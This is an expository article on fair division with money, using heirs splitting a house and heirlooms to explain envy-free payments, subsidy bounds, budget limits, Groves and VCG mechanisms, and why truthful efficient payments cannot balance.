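Ben can defend his extra 10 by saying that he gives up more than Cara, since he would have loved the house and she hardly cares about it. If compensation is for a loss, the person who loses more should get more. Cara can reply that they each inherited a third and are both getting cash, so how much he likes a house he isn't getting should make no difference.

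Her reply is stronger if her low value reflects her means. If she bids 30 because she can't afford more, Knaster's procedure pays her less for being poor, while an envy-free division pays her as much as it pays Ben. Ben's argument is stronger if the difference in their values comes from taste, for example if he has lived in the house for years and would have to move.

Experiments don't settle which test people prefer. Gal and colleagues review several laboratory studies in which envy-freeness mattered to participants but often came second to efficiency or equality. In one study, people preferred imperfect divisions that followed no fairness criterion to those produced by fair-division algorithms. But researchers usually assigned the values or chose the goods, so participants were not dividing anything they cared about.

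Envy-free payments may not settle which goods a group should choose to divide. *Multi-Apartment Rent Division* considers friends who must first agree on which apartment to rent. Finding envy-free rents for each apartment doesn't tell them which one to choose, since one friend may strongly prefer the first and another the second. Heirs face a similar problem if they can keep the family house or exchange it for another, because Ana may prefer an envy-free division with one house and Ben an envy-free division with the other.

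### When the heirs have unequal shares

The ordinary test also assumes equal claims. Suppose the will leaves half of the house to Cara and a quarter each to Ana and Ben. Cara should not have to accept the same payment as Ben. Elmalem and colleagues replace the usual comparison with

$$\frac{v_i(A_i) + t_i}{w_i} \geq \frac{v_i(A_j) + t_j}{w_j},$$

where $w_i$ is agent $i$'s share. With shares in the ratio 1 : 1 : 2, Cara must receive exactly twice as much as Ben. If Ben gets $x$, Ana pays $3x$. She is satisfied if $90 - 3x \geq x$, and Ben is satisfied if $x \geq 60 - 3x$, so $x$ lies between 15 and 22.5. Cara receives between 30 and 45.

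The conversion from subsidies to transfers also needs adjusting. The smallest subsidies are now 60 for Ben and 120 for Cara, 180 in total. Elmalem and colleagues subtract this total in proportion to the shares, so Ana and Ben give up 45 each and Cara gives up 90. The transfers are then −45 for Ana, +15 for Ben and +30 for Cara, at the low end of the range.

When shares are unequal, a family also can no longer start from arbitrary piles. Suppose Ana has twice Ben's share and values a piano and a clock at 31 each, while Ben values each at 30. If each takes one item, Ana is satisfied only if half of her transfer exceeds Ben's transfer by at least 15.5, and Ben only if it exceeds his by at most 15. No transfers can satisfy both, whoever takes which item. They can instead give both items to Ana, who then pays Ben between 20 and 20.67.

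## How much money must change hands, and what to do when agents lack it

Payments can always remove envy from an efficient allocation, but the heirs may not have enough cash to make them. In case A, Ana must pay at least 40 to keep the house. With many goods, the amounts depend mainly on who gets what, and a careful division can keep them small.

### Measuring the amounts

If every value doubled, every payment would double too, so a limit on payments has to be stated relative to what the goods are worth. The usual convention defines one *unit* as the most that any single good is worth to anyone. For the house, a unit is 90. If the highest value any heir places on a single heirloom is 3,000, a unit is 3,000.

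Elmalem and colleagues distinguish several amounts that a group may want to limit. When Ana has the house and the payments are as low as envy-freeness allows, they are:

| | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Largest subsidy to one agent | A sponsor | 60 |
| Total subsidy | A sponsor | 120 |
| Largest payment by one agent | The heirs | 40 |
| Total money that changes hands | The heirs | 40 |

Suppose a sponsor could remove all envy without giving anyone more than $T$. Taking the smallest subsidy away from everybody creates no envy and leaves at least one agent with nothing, so the total is at most $(n-1)T$. To balance the payments, each agent gives up the average subsidy. Nobody then pays more than that average, which is at most

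$$\frac{n-1}{n}\,T.$$

The money that changes hands is at most $nT/4$. To see this, let $x$ be the average subsidy, let $k$ be the number of agents who end up paying, and let $D$ be the total they pay. Each of them pays at most $x$, so $D \leq kx$. Each of the other $n-k$ agents receives at most $T-x$, so $D \leq (n-k)(T-x)$. Multiplying the first inequality by $(T-x)/T$ and the second by $x/T$, and adding them, gives

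$$D \leq \frac{n\,x\,(T-x)}{T} \leq \frac{nT}{4},$$

because $x(T-x)$ is largest when $x$ is half of $T$.

Neither limit can be lower in general. If a single good is worth $T$ to everyone, whoever gets it must pay $T/n$ to each of the others. If there are $n/2$ such goods, each agent who gets one pays $T/2$, for a total of $nT/4$.

A limit on the largest subsidy therefore also limits the other three amounts, but the reverse is not true. If three agents value each of two goods at 2, and two of them take one good each, the third needs a subsidy of 2. The total is the same as if two agents had each needed 1, but one agent needs all of it. Elmalem and colleagues prove the limit of $nT/4$ only for agents with equal shares and leave unequal shares as an open problem.

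### Why one unit each is enough

An efficient allocation can require much more than one unit of money in side payments. Suppose three heirs value each of ten heirlooms at 1. Giving everything to one heir, Ana, is efficient, but she has to pay each of the others 10/3, almost seven units in total. If the heirs take four, three and three heirlooms instead, the one with four pays only 1/3 to each of the others.

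Halpern and Shah tested over 100,000 artificial problems and over 3,000 real ones, then conjectured that with additive valuations there is always an allocation that needs a total subsidy of at most $n-1$ units. Brustle, Dippel and colleagues proved the conjecture in *One Dollar Each Eliminates Envy* (2019) and showed that no agent needs more than one unit.

Their algorithm works in rounds until no goods are left. In each round, it gives every agent one of the remaining goods, matching agents to goods so that the round's total value is as high as possible. The last round may have too few goods for everyone, so the agents' bundles can differ in size by one.

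Payments can make the resulting allocation envy-free because no exchange of whole bundles raises total value. Any exchange that did would also raise the total value in at least one round, but the algorithm chose the best matching in every round.

It is harder to show that the payments are small. Each agent likes the good she gets in one round at least as much as anything left for the next. She therefore envies another agent by at most her value for the good that agent got in the first round, which is at most one unit. But the subsidies depend on the heaviest paths in the envy graph, and the envy along a path through all $n$ agents could total $n-1$ units.

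Lu and colleagues give a short proof that this cannot happen. Take any path and number its agents in order from 1 to $k$. Let $w_r$ be the part of the path's weight that comes from the goods of round $r$. Let $F_r$ be agent $k$'s highest value for any good still available when round $r$ starts, or 0 if there are none.

In round $r$, the algorithm could have given each of the agents 1 to $k-1$ the good that went to the next agent on the path, and given agent $k$ her favourite among the goods left for later rounds. This would have changed the round's total value by $w_r + F_{r+1}$ minus agent $k$'s value for the good she actually got. The change cannot be positive, because the algorithm chose the best matching. Since agent $k$ valued the good she got at no more than $F_r$,

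$$w_r \leq F_r - F_{r+1}.$$

When we add up the rounds, everything on the right cancels except $F_1$, which is at most 1. So no path weighs more than one unit, and no agent needs a larger subsidy. A subsidy of one unit is sometimes necessary, for example when there is only one good and everyone values it at 1.

For the three heirs whose most treasured heirloom is worth 3,000, this means nobody has to pay more than 2,000, however many heirlooms there are. But the allocation may not be efficient. Suppose Ana values each of four clocks at 10 and Ben values each at 9. Repeated matching gives them two clocks each. Neither envies the other and no money changes hands, but the total value is 38. If Ana took all four, the total would be 40, but she would have to pay Ben at least 18 to keep him from envying her.

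The algorithm also requires the full list of goods in advance. *Online Fair Division with Subsidy* studies goods that arrive one at a time, where the group must assign each good immediately and be ready to remove all envy at any point. The total subsidy can then reach $m(n-1)$ units, even with additive valuations.

### Adding chores

An estate may include burdens, such as clearing the attic, and heirs may disagree about whether looking after the dog is a burden or a pleasure. Lu and colleagues prove that one unit of money each is still enough if valuations are additive and everyone values each item between −1 and 1.

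The method first combines chores with goods. If someone would still want the piano even if they also had to clear the attic, the two become a single item. If chores remain when no such pairs are left, the method finds an heir who likes two of the items and merges those two, adding a chore if somebody would still accept the combination. No combined item is worth more than one unit to anyone, because otherwise the method could have added another chore to it.

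If this uses up all the chores, repeated matching completes the allocation. If at least as many chores remain as combined items, Lu and colleagues convert the problem into one with only chores and solve it with a similar matching method. The difficult case is when some chores remain, but fewer than the combined items. They then start with a small group of agents and add the others one by one, rearranging bundles and lowering payments so that no agent envies another or is paid more than one unit. The whole procedure is computationally efficient.

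### When values are not additive

When goods can complement or substitute for one another, a unit is the most value that one good can add to any bundle. Brustle and colleagues show that, for $n$ agents with monotone valuations, a subsidy of $2(n-1)$ units per agent is always enough to eliminate envy, or $2(n-1)^2$ in total. They start with bundles for which nobody's envy exceeds one unit, then reassign those bundles to maximise total value. Kawase and colleagues later reduced the total to $(n^2-n-1)/2$ for three or more agents. Neither limit depends on the number of goods.

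For large groups, a total that grows with the square of $n$ is much worse than $n-1$. Dupre la Tour and Fujii (2025), in *Discrepancy And Fair Division For Non-Additive Valuations*, found a limit that grows more slowly, but only when $n$ is a power of a prime. It covers groups of 7, 8 or 9, for example, but not 6 or 10. Dupré la Tour and Suzuki (2026), in *Subquadratic Subsidies for Nonnegative or Nonpositive Valuations*, removed this restriction. They show that if no agent assigns a negative value to any bundle, or none assigns a positive one, the total subsidy need not exceed

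$$5\sqrt{2}\,(n-1)^{3/2}\sqrt{\log(4n)}.$$

The large constant makes this limit useful only for very large groups. With natural logarithms, it first falls below Kawase's at $n = 1{,}773$. The table gives the total subsidy in units:

| | 3 agents | 10 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive valuations | 2 | 9 | 9,999 |
| Monotone, quadratic limit | 2.5 | 44.5 | 50 million |
| Monotone, 2026 limit | 31.5 | 367 | 23 million |

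The proof begins with prices for piles of goods. If the group divides the goods into $n$ piles and assigns one to each agent so that total value is as high as possible, the piles can be priced, with the lowest price at zero, so that no agent prefers another pile at its price to her own. If the highest price is $q$, a sponsor can give each agent $q$ and charge her the price of her pile. This removes envy at a total cost of at most $(n-1)q$, so the aim is to find piles whose prices are close together.

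To find them, Dupré la Tour and Suzuki place the goods along a line and cut it into $n$ pieces, each of which becomes a pile. If a cut goes through a good, they assign that good at random, with probabilities that match its share in each piece. Some choice of cuts makes the average prices of all the piles equal. This follows from a topological theorem that Knaster, who invented the sealed-bid procedure, published with two colleagues in 1929.

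At most $n-1$ goods are then assigned at random, and moving one good changes any pile's price by at most 5. These changes mostly cancel out, so at least one way of assigning the cut goods keeps every price within roughly $\sqrt{n \log n}$ of the average. Multiplying this bound by the number of agents gives the new limit. The proof doesn't give an efficient algorithm, because the topological theorem guarantees that the right cuts exist but provides no fast way to find them.

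One unit per agent is still enough for some non-additive valuations. *Fair and Truthful Mechanism with Limited Subsidy* (Goko, Igarashi and colleagues, 2021) considers agents for whom each extra good adds either 0 or 1, and never adds more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one. Its rule is efficient and envy-free, makes honest reporting best for everyone, and pays no agent more than one unit, if it is allowed to leave some goods unassigned. With additive valuations, an efficient, envy-free and truthful rule may have to pay an agent as much as $m$ units.

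### What random values suggest

These limits cover the worst case. Wu (2026), in *Asymptotic Subsidies for Envy-Free Allocation*, studies what a large group would typically need if valuations are additive and each agent's value for each good is an independent random draw between 0 and 1. The answer depends on the remainder $r$ when $m$ is divided by $n$:

| Number of goods | Minimum total subsidy in a large group |
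|---|---|
| Not a multiple of $n$ | About $n-r$ |
| Equal to $n$ | Grows like $\log n$ |
| $2n$, $3n$ or any higher multiple of $n$ | Almost certainly 0 |

With 1,000 agents and 2,000 goods, the group would probably need no money. One more good would raise the subsidy to about one unit per agent, because whoever got the extra good would have something worth almost 1 to many of the others. But if nearly everyone needs about the same subsidy, most of it cancels out when the group balances the payments.

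Independent values are the most favourable case, because different people tend to want different goods. Heirs often agree on which heirlooms are best, which brings the family closer to the worst case.

### When each agent has limited cash

Even a small payment may be more than one of the agents can afford. Bredereck and colleagues give each agent $i$ a budget $b_i$, the most she can pay. If the group has already chosen an allocation, a linear program can quickly find suitable payments or show that there are none. It looks for transfers that satisfy

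$$v_i(A_i) + t_i \geq v_i(A_j) + t_j, \qquad t_i \geq -b_i, \qquad \sum_i t_i = 0$$

for all agents $i$ and $j$.

If Ana has only 35, this program has no solution. Giving the house to someone else would not help, because that allocation is not envy-freeable. Agents can also have too little money when each has most of what the good is worth. Suppose four agents each value a single good at 3 and have 2 in money. Whoever gets the good must pay each of the other three 0.75, for a total of 2.25, which is more than the 2 that agent has.

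With several goods, a different allocation may solve the problem. Bredereck and colleagues give this example:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Agent 2 values each good more than the others do, so giving her all three is efficient, but she has no money to compensate the others. Instead, agent 1 can take good 1 and pay 2 to agent 3, while agent 2 takes the other two goods. Nobody is envious, and total value falls from 10 to 8.

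For additive valuations, Bredereck and colleagues also find a budget that is always large enough. Let $h_i$ be the most that agent $i$ values any single good. If every agent has at least

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) h_i,$$

the group can use repeated matching and afford the payments. The proof shows that no other agent needs a subsidy more than $h_i$ larger than agent $i$'s. In the balanced version, agent $i$ pays the average difference between the $n$ agents' subsidies and her own. Since the difference from herself is zero, she pays at most $(n-1)/n$ of $h_i$. The limit depends on her own values, so an heir who values no heirloom above 900 needs at most 600, even if a sibling values one at 3,000.

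Bredereck and colleagues prove that deciding whether an envy-free solution exists is NP-hard when values are whole numbers and each agent's budget is $h_i - 1$. This is consistent with the previous result, because $h_i - 1$ is less than $(1-1/n)h_i$ exactly when $h_i < n$, that is, when there are more agents than units of money in the value of the best good.

The proof uses such cases, starting from the problem of packing objects of different sizes into $k$ boxes so that every box holds exactly $B$. The objects become goods, and $k$ agents value them at their sizes. Another $(k+1)B - k$ agents want only one special good, which they value at $B$. There are thus $(k+1)B$ agents in total, and the best good is worth $B$. Everyone can pay at most $B-1$. Each agent who wants the special good but does not get it must receive at least 1, and there are so many of them that everyone else must pay the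 full $B-1$. The $k$ agents can do this without envying the recipients only if each of them has goods worth exactly $B$, which is a perfect packing.

Three heirs who state their values in whole dollars are far from this case. If each of them values some heirloom at 3,000, budgets of 2,000 are enough. With smaller budgets, a solution is not guaranteed, and looking for one can be hard even in a small group. For example, two agents with the same values and no cash have to split the goods into two piles of exactly equal value, which is another NP-hard problem. With ten heirlooms and three heirs, however, a computer can solve the linear program for each of the 59,049 allocations.

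### Trading total value for smaller payments

A group that is short of cash may have to accept a lower total value. Narayan, Suzuki and Vetta (2021), in *Two Birds With One Stone*, study how much it has to give up. A variant of their main example has three siblings who inherit 100 coins. One is a collector who values each coin at 1, and the other two value each coin at 0.6. These are the smallest payments that avoid envy:

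| Coins for the collector | Total value | The collector pays |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 73.6 | 0.4 |
| 75 | 90 | 25 |
| 100 | 100 | 40 |

An almost equal split needs hardly any money but loses more than a quarter of the possible value. To reach 90% of that value, the collector has to pay 25 units, and the payment would double with twice as many coins.

Narayan and colleagues prove that this problem is general. With additive valuations, any envy-free outcome with balanced payments achieves at least $1/n$ of the highest possible total value, and repeated matching does so with payments that don't grow with the number of goods. But for any higher share $\alpha$, there are cases where one agent has to pay at least

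$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\alpha - \frac{1}{n}\right)^2 m.$$

If all agents place the same value on the whole estate, the share that is possible with small payments rises from $1/n$ to something proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the trade-off remains.

They also describe a way to choose a point between the extremes. The group starts from an efficient allocation and gives each agent just enough of her goods to reach a share $\alpha$ of what they are all worth to her. It then divides the remaining goods by repeated matching. If $V^*$ is the most that any agent's bundle is worth to her in the efficient allocation, at most

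$$\frac{n}{2}\left(\alpha V^* + 2\right)$$

units change hands. Narayan and colleagues state twice this amount, because they add what agents pay to what others receive. The family could try different values of $\alpha$ until everyone can afford the payments.

The trade-off is much milder if the group judges outcomes by *Nash welfare*, the geometric mean of the agents' utilities, which favours more equal divisions. For any monotone valuations, some envy-free outcome achieves at least $e^{-1/e}$, about 69%, of the highest Nash welfare possible without payments. With additive valuations, at most $n^2$ units need to change hands to achieve this, however many goods there are.

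### What to try when cash is short

If there are several goods, the cheapest remedy is usually to change the allocation. The family can run the linear program on both the efficient allocation and the one from repeated matching, then compare the results. It can also choose payments at the low end of the envy-free range.

This doesn't help Ana if the house is the only good. Suppose she has 10 in cash and needs 40. Bredereck and colleagues mention a proposal by Bilò and colleagues to sell some goods and use the proceeds as compensation. If the heirs also own a car that none of them wants, they can sell it and Ana can put her share towards the house. But Ben and Cara are each entitled to a third of the proceeds, so the car must sell for 90 to cover her shortfall of 30. Selling a good also loses value if the buyer pays less than it is worth to one of the heirs.

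Ana could instead pay in instalments. She might give Ben and Cara 5 each now and owe each of them another 15, with the house as security. They should get the same schedule, because if Cara received her money years before Ben, he could reasonably envy her. Ana should also pay interest to make up for the delay, and Ben and Cara have to trust that she will pay. If she borrowed the 30 from a bank, they would get their money at once, but she would owe the bank interest. If the interest came to 6, she would be left with 44 instead of 50, still far more than the 20 that each of the others receives.

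If Ana can raise only 30, the heirs could settle for a proportional division. She would pay Ben 20 and Cara 10, a third of what the house is worth to each of them, although Cara would then envy Ben. Proportional division also requires less money in general. Lu and colleagues cite a result that, for additive valuations and an even number of agents, a total subsidy of $n/4$ units is always enough for a proportional division, compared with $n-1$ for an envy-free one.

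## Paying agents to report honestly, and why the payments do not sum to zero

The payments so far assume that the group knows what each good is worth to each agent. If the heirs have to rely on each other's reports, some may gain by lying. Suppose they agree on the low end of the envy-free range, where Ana pays each of the others a third of the second-highest value. Ben receives 20 if he truthfully reports his value of 60. If he reports 89, Ana still gets the house, but he receives almost 30. If the payment depends on Ana's own report instead, she gains by reporting less than 90.

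In the 1970s, economists found payment rules that make honest reporting each agent's best choice, whatever the others report. Under these rules, however, the payments almost never sum to zero.

### Giving each agent the total as her own goal

The idea goes back to Theodore Groves. Let $\hat v_j$ be the valuation that agent $j$ reports, which may differ from her true valuation $v_j$. The rule picks the allocation $A^*$ with the highest reported total value and pays each agent the value that the others report for their own bundles:

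$$t_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(A^*_j).$$

Agent $i$'s utility is then

$$v_i(A^*_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(A^*_j),$$

which is the total value of the allocation, counting her own bundle at its true value. If she reports honestly, this is exactly the sum that the rule maximises, so she gets the allocation she would have picked herself. A lie can only lead to an allocation that is equally good for her or worse. As Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, puts the logic, the payments make the individual's objective coincide with the group's. The argument doesn't require the others to be honest, because agent $i$ takes their reports as given.

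In the house example, Ana gets the house and no money, while Ben and Cara each receive 90. Ben could win the house by reporting 100, but he would then get a house worth 60 to him instead of 90 in cash.

The drawback is that a sponsor would have to pay 180 to settle who gets a house worth 90. In general, the subsidies come to $n-1$ times the total value. Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, suggest reducing this cost for a public project by asking only a random sample of the population. The subsidies grow with the square of the sample size, while the harm from a wrong decision grows with the number of people left out. They show that the best sample size grows no faster than the cube root of the population. In one of their simulations, with no prior reason to think the project good or bad on average, the best sample size for a million people was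 238.

Three heirs can't sample themselves, but they can charge for taking part. Adding any amount $h_i$ that depends only on the others' reports leaves agent $i$'s incentives unchanged, since nothing she says affects it. The general form of a Groves mechanism is therefore

$$t_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(A^*_j) + h_i(\hat v_{-i}),$$

where $\hat v_{-i}$ stands for everyone's reports except agent $i$'s.

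### The pivotal mechanism and Ana's 60

The best-known choice of $h_i$ subtracts the highest total value the others could have reached without agent $i$. Each agent then pays for the loss her presence causes the others. Economists call this VCG, after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, or the pivotal mechanism, because only agents whose reports change what happens to the others have to pay.

In case A, the calculation for honest reports is:

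| | Others' value with her | Others' value without her | Transfer | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 60 | −60 | 30 |
| Ben | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Cara | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

Without Ana, Ben would have had the house, which he values at 60, so she pays 60. Ben and Cara pay nothing because their presence doesn't change who gets the house. With a single good, this is the same as a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

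That would be fine if the heirs were buying the house from someone else, but they already own it. The 60 has to leave the group, so Ben and Cara get nothing for their shares. Ana is left with 30, no more than her third was worth to her.

If the heirs promise to share out everything Ana pays, at least one of them can gain by pushing up the amount. If they split the 60 equally, Ana pays 40 on balance and the others get 20 each, which is again the low end of the envy-free range, and Ben again has a reason to report 89. If they give the whole 60 to Cara, she can report 89 herself and collect 89. They can safely return some of the money through rebates that don't depend on the recipient's own report, but no such rebates return all of it for every possible set of reports.

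### Cara's 90 and the missing 60

Case B has the opposite problem. It leaves out Ben and lets Cara withdraw with her house. Without Ana, Cara would keep a house worth 30 to her, so Ana pays 30. Without Cara, Ana would have no house, and with Cara she has one worth 90, so Cara receives 90. Someone has to cover the difference of 60.

The sale creates a gain of 60, and the mechanism gives each of them the whole gain. Ana pays 30 for a house worth 90 to her, and Cara gets 90 for a house worth 30 to her. Each one's price is the other's report, so neither can improve her own price by lying. If they traded at the midpoint of their reports instead, the budget would balance, but Cara could raise the price from 60 to 85 by claiming that the house was worth 80 to her.

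No other Groves mechanism does better if neither Ana nor Cara may ever lose by taking part. Let $a$ be Ana's value and $c$ Cara's. Under a Groves mechanism, Ana's utility is $\max(a,c) + h_A(c)$. If $a = 0$, this is $c + h_A(c)$, which must not be negative, so $h_A(c) \geq -c$. Cara's utility is $\max(a,c) + h_C(a)$. If $c > a$, this is $c + h_C(a)$, which must be at least $c$, so $h_C(a) \geq 0$. When a sale takes place, Ana therefore pays at most $c$ and Cara receives at least $a$. The deficit is at least $a - c$, the entire gain from the trade.

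A sponsor can limit the deficit by relaxing the condition on losses. In *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade*, Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla (2026) keep honesty optimal whatever the others report, but require individual rationality only *ex interim*, meaning that each trader expects not to lose. If both traders' values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the largest possible deficit falls from 100 to 25.

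Their mechanism uses the price that would clear a large market of such buyers and sellers, which is 50 here. Ana pays an extra charge equal to what Cara would have earned by selling at 50, minus the average of that amount. This is 20 minus 12.5, or 7.5, which brings Ana's total payment to 37.5. Cara's extra charge is what Ana would have gained by buying at 50, minus its average. This is 40 minus 12.5, or 27.5, which reduces what Cara receives to 62.5. The sponsor pays the difference of 25. Neither extra charge depends on the payer's own report, and each averages zero.

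The average deficit stays at about 17, so the sponsor avoids large losses but saves nothing in the long run. The traders bear more risk. For example, if Ana valued the house at 70 and Cara at 80, there would be no sale, but Cara would still owe 7.5.

### Why an efficient and honest rule has to be a Groves mechanism

For a single good, a short argument shows that no efficient and strategyproof rule avoids these problems.

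Suppose the highest report among Ana's rivals is 60. All reports that win her the house must give her the same transfer, because otherwise she would choose the winning report with the largest transfer, whether or not it was true. The same applies to all reports that lose. Winning must therefore cost her a fixed amount more than losing, and that amount must be 60. If it were 70, Ana would rather lose when her value was 65, although efficiency requires her to win. If it were 50, she would rather win when her value was 55, although efficiency requires her to lose. Her transfer is therefore an amount that depends only on the others' reports, minus 60 if she wins. A rule with transfers of this form is a Groves mechanism.

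Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved the general result for agents who may have any valuation at all. Holmström showed that it also holds when the designer can rule out some valuations, provided that any possible valuation can change smoothly into any other without leaving the set of possible valuations. This condition is always met if mixing two possible valuations gives a third possible one. For example, Groves mechanisms remain the only choice even if the designer assumes that all valuations are additive. Holmström called the result negative because the transfers need not sum to zero.

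The condition matters. Suppose that Ana and Cara can each value a good only at 0 or 1. Cara holds the good and has to sell it to Ana for 1/2 whenever Ana reports 1. Ana gains by telling the truth, Cara's report has no effect, the good always goes to someone who values it most, and the payments sum to zero. But if Ana's value could also be 0.4 and Cara's 0.2, Ana should get the good because she values it more, yet she would refuse to pay 1/2 for it. When such intermediate values are possible, the price has to depend on the rival's report.

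### Why the payments cannot balance

Let $V^*$ be the highest total value. With honest reports, a Groves mechanism gives agent $i$ a utility of $V^* + h_i(v_{-i})$. If the transfers sum to zero, the utilities must add up to $V^*$, so

$$nV^* + \sum_i h_i(v_{-i}) = V^*, \qquad\text{so}\qquad (n-1)V^* = -\sum_i h_i(v_{-i}).$$

Each term on the right does not depend on one agent's value, so exact balance is possible only if the highest total value can be written as a sum of such terms. The converse is also true, since the designer could use those terms to choose the $h_i$.

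When two agents compete for one good, $V^*$ is the larger of their values. Balance would require two functions $f$ and $g$ with

$$\max(v_1, v_2) = f(v_1) + g(v_2).$$

Suppose each agent's value is either 0 or 1. When the two values are equal, the maximum is 0 in one case and 1 in the other, which adds up to 1. When they differ, the maximum is 1 in both cases, which adds up to 2. But the right-hand side adds up to $f(0)+f(1)+g(0)+g(1)$ for either pair of cases. This would make 1 equal to 2, so no such functions exist.

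For more agents, we sum over all $2^n$ ways of giving each agent a value of 0 or 1, with a plus sign if an even number of agents have the value 1 and a minus sign if the number is odd. Any term that ignores some agent sums to zero, because switching that agent's value changes the sign but not the term. The highest value is 1 in every case except the one where all agents have the value 0. If it were 1 there too, its sum would be zero, so the actual sum is $-1$. The highest value is therefore not a sum of terms that each ignore some agent, and no Groves mechanism balances.

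The proof makes no assumption about who owned the good or whether anyone may refuse, so it covers both case A and case B. It also works with any two values in place of 0 and 1, so the result still holds if everyone is known to value the house at between 59 and 61, unless the heirs also know who values it most. The result also holds with more goods, since agents might value all ten heirlooms at 0 or all ten at 1.

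The same sum gives a minimum for the imbalance. For two agents with values of 0 or 100, the imbalances in the four cases, with their signs, must add up to $-100$ whatever the designer chooses for $h_1$ and $h_2$, so at least one of them is 25 or more in size. With ten agents, this minimum is less than 1, so it does not rule out much better results in large groups. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (2016) likewise finds that the impossibility is not too restrictive when there are many agents.

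*Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) credits the impossibility result to Green and Laffont, who focused mainly on public goods. It credits Hurwicz and Walker with extending the result to the exchange of private goods in 1990.

### Giving up efficiency is not enough

The heirs might accept an occasional inefficient allocation if this balanced the budget. Zhao (2024), in *Strategy-proof and anonymous allocation mechanisms in economies with an indivisible good*, shows that this concession alone does not help two or three agents who insist on equal treatment. The only strategyproof rule that treats them alike and balances the budget exactly is one that never gives anyone the good. Zhao builds on an earlier theorem by Kato and colleagues, which covers rules that always allocate the good.

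These results concern rules that don't involve chance. If the heirs drew lots for the house and ignored the reports, they would have no reason to lie and no money to pay, but Ana would get the house only one time in three. They could also treat one heir differently from the others, but they would have to justify this to that heir.

When a group chooses among at least three outcomes and its members may value them in any way, even inefficient strategyproof rules resemble Groves mechanisms. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes a theorem by Roberts for this setting. If a strategyproof rule can produce every outcome, it must maximise a weighted sum of the agents' values plus a fixed bonus for each outcome, so the designer can choose only the weights and the bonuses.

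### Why a queue is different

Exact balance is possible when at least three agents divide places in a queue and each loses a constant amount for every day she waits. Mitra (2001), in *Mechanism design in queueing problems*, credits this result to earlier work with Sen. Suijs (1995), in *On Incentive Compatibility and Budget Balancedness in Public Decision Making*, also identifies a class of problems where a Groves mechanism balances.

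Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each need a roofer for one day, and each day of delay costs them 90, 60 and 30 respectively. The efficient order is Ana, Ben, Cara, since those with the highest costs should wait least. Ben waits one day and Cara two, for a total cost of 120.

This total is easier to analyse pair by pair. In each pair, the person with the lower daily cost waits one day for the other, so

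$$V^* = -\sum_{i<j} \min(c_i, c_j),$$

where $c_i$ is agent $i$'s daily cost. The three pairs cost 60, 30 and 30, which again makes 120. With three agents, each pair leaves somebody out, so the total passes the test that the house fails. With only two, the single pair involves everyone, and balance is impossible.

The designer can now set

$$h_i = \frac{n-1}{n-2} \sum_{\substack{j<k \\ j,k \neq i}} \min(c_j, c_k).$$

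Each pair appears in the $h_i$ of the $n-2$ agents outside it, so these terms add up to exactly $-(n-1)V^*$. For the three roofs, the result is:

| | Cost of waiting | Others' cost | $h_i$ | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 120 | 60 | −60 |
| Ben | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Cara | 60 | 60 | 120 | +60 |

Ana pays Cara 60, and no money leaves the group. If Ana reported a daily cost of 50 to avoid the payment, she would go second and lose 90 by waiting. If Ben reported 100 to go first, he would pay 90 instead of losing 60.

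The exception disappears if there are two roofers, so that only one of the three people has to wait. The efficient cost is then the lowest of the three daily costs, which depends on all three at once. In the signed sum over values of 0 and 1, only the case where everyone has the value 1 contributes, so the sum is not zero and balance fails. Mitra and Mutuswami (2006) report that efficiency, honesty and balance are typically hard to combine when there are several servers.

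Ownership can also cause problems here. If Ana had already booked the first day, she would be paying 60 for a place that was already hers. Suijs shows that the balanced mechanisms in his class cannot respect a certain kind of individual right. Mitra finds that some queueing problems allow a mechanism in which everybody is willing to take part.

### What a mediator would have to know

A designer who knew all the values would not need reports. Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, asks how much less information would be enough. In the paper, a group can keep the status quo or choose another outcome, but nobody may end up worse off than under the status quo. For Ana and Cara, the status quo is that Cara keeps the house.

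Suppose a mediator has an estimate $r$ of the largest total gain the group could make. The agents report their values, and the mediator changes the status quo only if the reported gain is at least $\frac{n-1}{n}r$. When it does, each agent receives the Groves payment minus $\frac{n-1}{n}r$. Otherwise nobody pays anything. Honest reporting is the best strategy even if the estimate is wrong.

The true gain from selling Cara's house is 60. The outcome for different estimates is:

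| Estimate $r$ | Ana pays | Cara receives | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55 | 65 | −10 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 80 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| 130 | No sale | No sale | 0 |

The sale goes through without a deficit if the true gain lies between $\frac{n-1}{n}r$ and the estimate $r$. For two people, the estimate may therefore be up to twice the true gain, but for ten people the true gain must be at least 90% of the estimate. The range narrows because a Groves mechanism raises every agent's utility by one unit whenever the total gain rises by one. If no agent may lose at the bottom of the range, each of the $n$ agents must gain at least the width of the range at the top. Their combined gains can't exceed the total gain, which is $r$ at the top, so the width is at most $r/n$.

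Exact balance is much harder to achieve. When the sale goes through under this rule, the payments sum to zero only if the estimate equals the true gain. Nakamura proves that when there are at least three possible outcomes, no rule that is efficient, elicits honest reports and leaves nobody worse off can guarantee balance. This applies, for example, to a mediator who knows only that the gain is 0, 50 or 60.

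Other information can be enough even if the mediator does not know the gain. If everyone knew that Ana valued the house at more than 60 and Cara at less than 60, they could trade at a fixed price of 60. The sale would be efficient, both would gain, the payments would balance, and neither would have a reason to lie.

Nakamura suggests that a mediator in a boundary dispute between two farmers could estimate the gain from land records and crop yields. That is plausible for a field, but the value of a family house depends largely on what it means to the heirs. A mediator who is unsure and has no outside money should choose a high estimate, because an estimate below the true gain causes a deficit. But an estimate that is far too high will prevent a worthwhile sale.

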